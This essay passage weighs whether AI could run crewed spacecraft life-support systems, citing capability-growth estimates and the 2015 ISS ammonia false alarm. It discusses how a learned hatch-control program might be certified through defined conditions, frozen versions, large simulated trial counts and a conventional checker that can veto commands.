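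Some people who build these systems agree. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes a language-model assistant for looking after satellites' power supplies, whose developers say it can for now serve only as a copilot or handle parts of a task. They expect later versions to send repair commands directly. Wang, who is generally enthusiastic about AI in space, thinks its most credible role in life support is to advise within a conservative control system.

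The first reply is that capability is rising quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimates that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, 3 hours would become about 24 hours in just over a year. A crewed ship takes many years to design, so judging full autonomy by today's models could be a mistake. But models would still fail one in five tasks of that length. If METR's curve of success rate against task length kept its shape, the length of task they can complete 99% of the time would grow from 4 minutes to only half an hour over the same period.

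The second reply seems stronger to me than it is usually given credit for being, and it does not depend on a forecast.

A flight system can be much narrower than a general model, and engineers can verify it far more thoroughly. Astrobee's network performed one small task, and a conventional program checked its output.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a language model on the ground to design controllers, run experiments on them and analyse the results, but not to fly the spacecraft. The system accepts a result only after repeating it with new random starting values and removing the model's changes one at a time to see which of them mattered. The crew would then fly with a fixed controller that engineers could examine for as long as they liked.

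A false alarm on the space station shows how a narrow system and a broader one might divide the work in an emergency. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that ammonia, a toxic coolant, might be leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian segment. Controllers noticed that other signs of a leak were missing, traced the alarm to a faulty data unit and cleared it by restarting the unit.

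*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes how a ship on its way to Mars could handle the same alarm. Simple logic, approved before the flight, closes off the ventilation at once. A diagnostic program then ranks three explanations (a real leak, a false reading or some other fault in the cooling system) while the crew contribute evidence. Because the ventilation is already off, the crew still have time to think if the ranking is wrong. The paper proposes this design but does not show that a crew using it would reach the right answer without Houston.

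### Certifying a learned system for flight

To certify a learned program that chooses which hatch to close during a leak, engineers would first have to state the conditions it is meant for, including the ship's layout, the range of leak rates and which sensors might be broken. The program would also need a way to detect when it was outside those conditions. Astrobee's network had none, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding one so that the planner can ignore the network's guess when the surroundings are unfamiliar.

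The engineers would then have to freeze the program. If it kept learning during the voyage, or if its developer sent an update, the earlier tests would describe a different system. An update that fixed one fault might introduce another, so they would have to repeat at least some of the tests on each new version.

Testers would need about three million trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the hatch program errs less than once in a million decisions. Only a simulator could run that many, and the result would be no more reliable than the simulator. Banerjee and colleagues tested first in simulation, then with a robot floating on a smooth granite table, and then on the station. A hatch program could go through the same stages, with leaks in a pressure chamber as the middle one.

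A separate checker could reduce the burden. It might be a short conventional program that blocks any command to close a hatch if doing so would trap a person on the wrong side or cut the crew off from their escape vehicle. Engineers could test such a program far more completely than a neural network. They would have to certify the checker and its sensors to the highest standard, but the neural network could then occasionally be wrong without killing anyone. The network could still waste time, so the checker would also need a default action if time ran short.

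The tests would have to run on the computer that will fly. On Astrobee, the processor's load varied between sessions, which affected how much planning the robot could finish in time, and the team had to adjust the software's settings to keep it dependable. A hatch program that gives the right answer in two seconds on a desktop computer may take ten on a slow, radiation-resistant processor that is also running the alarms. The tests would also have to give real crews false alarms and wrong advice, to show whether they catch more mistakes than the AutoCAMS students did.

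The first of these steps would be difficult for a general language model, because it accepts almost any input and nobody can list the conditions it is meant for. Engineers could make the problem manageable by limiting the model to a short list of commands that the checker can veto. But most of the safety case would then depend on the list and the checker, and the engineers would have to show that the language model added enough to justify including it.
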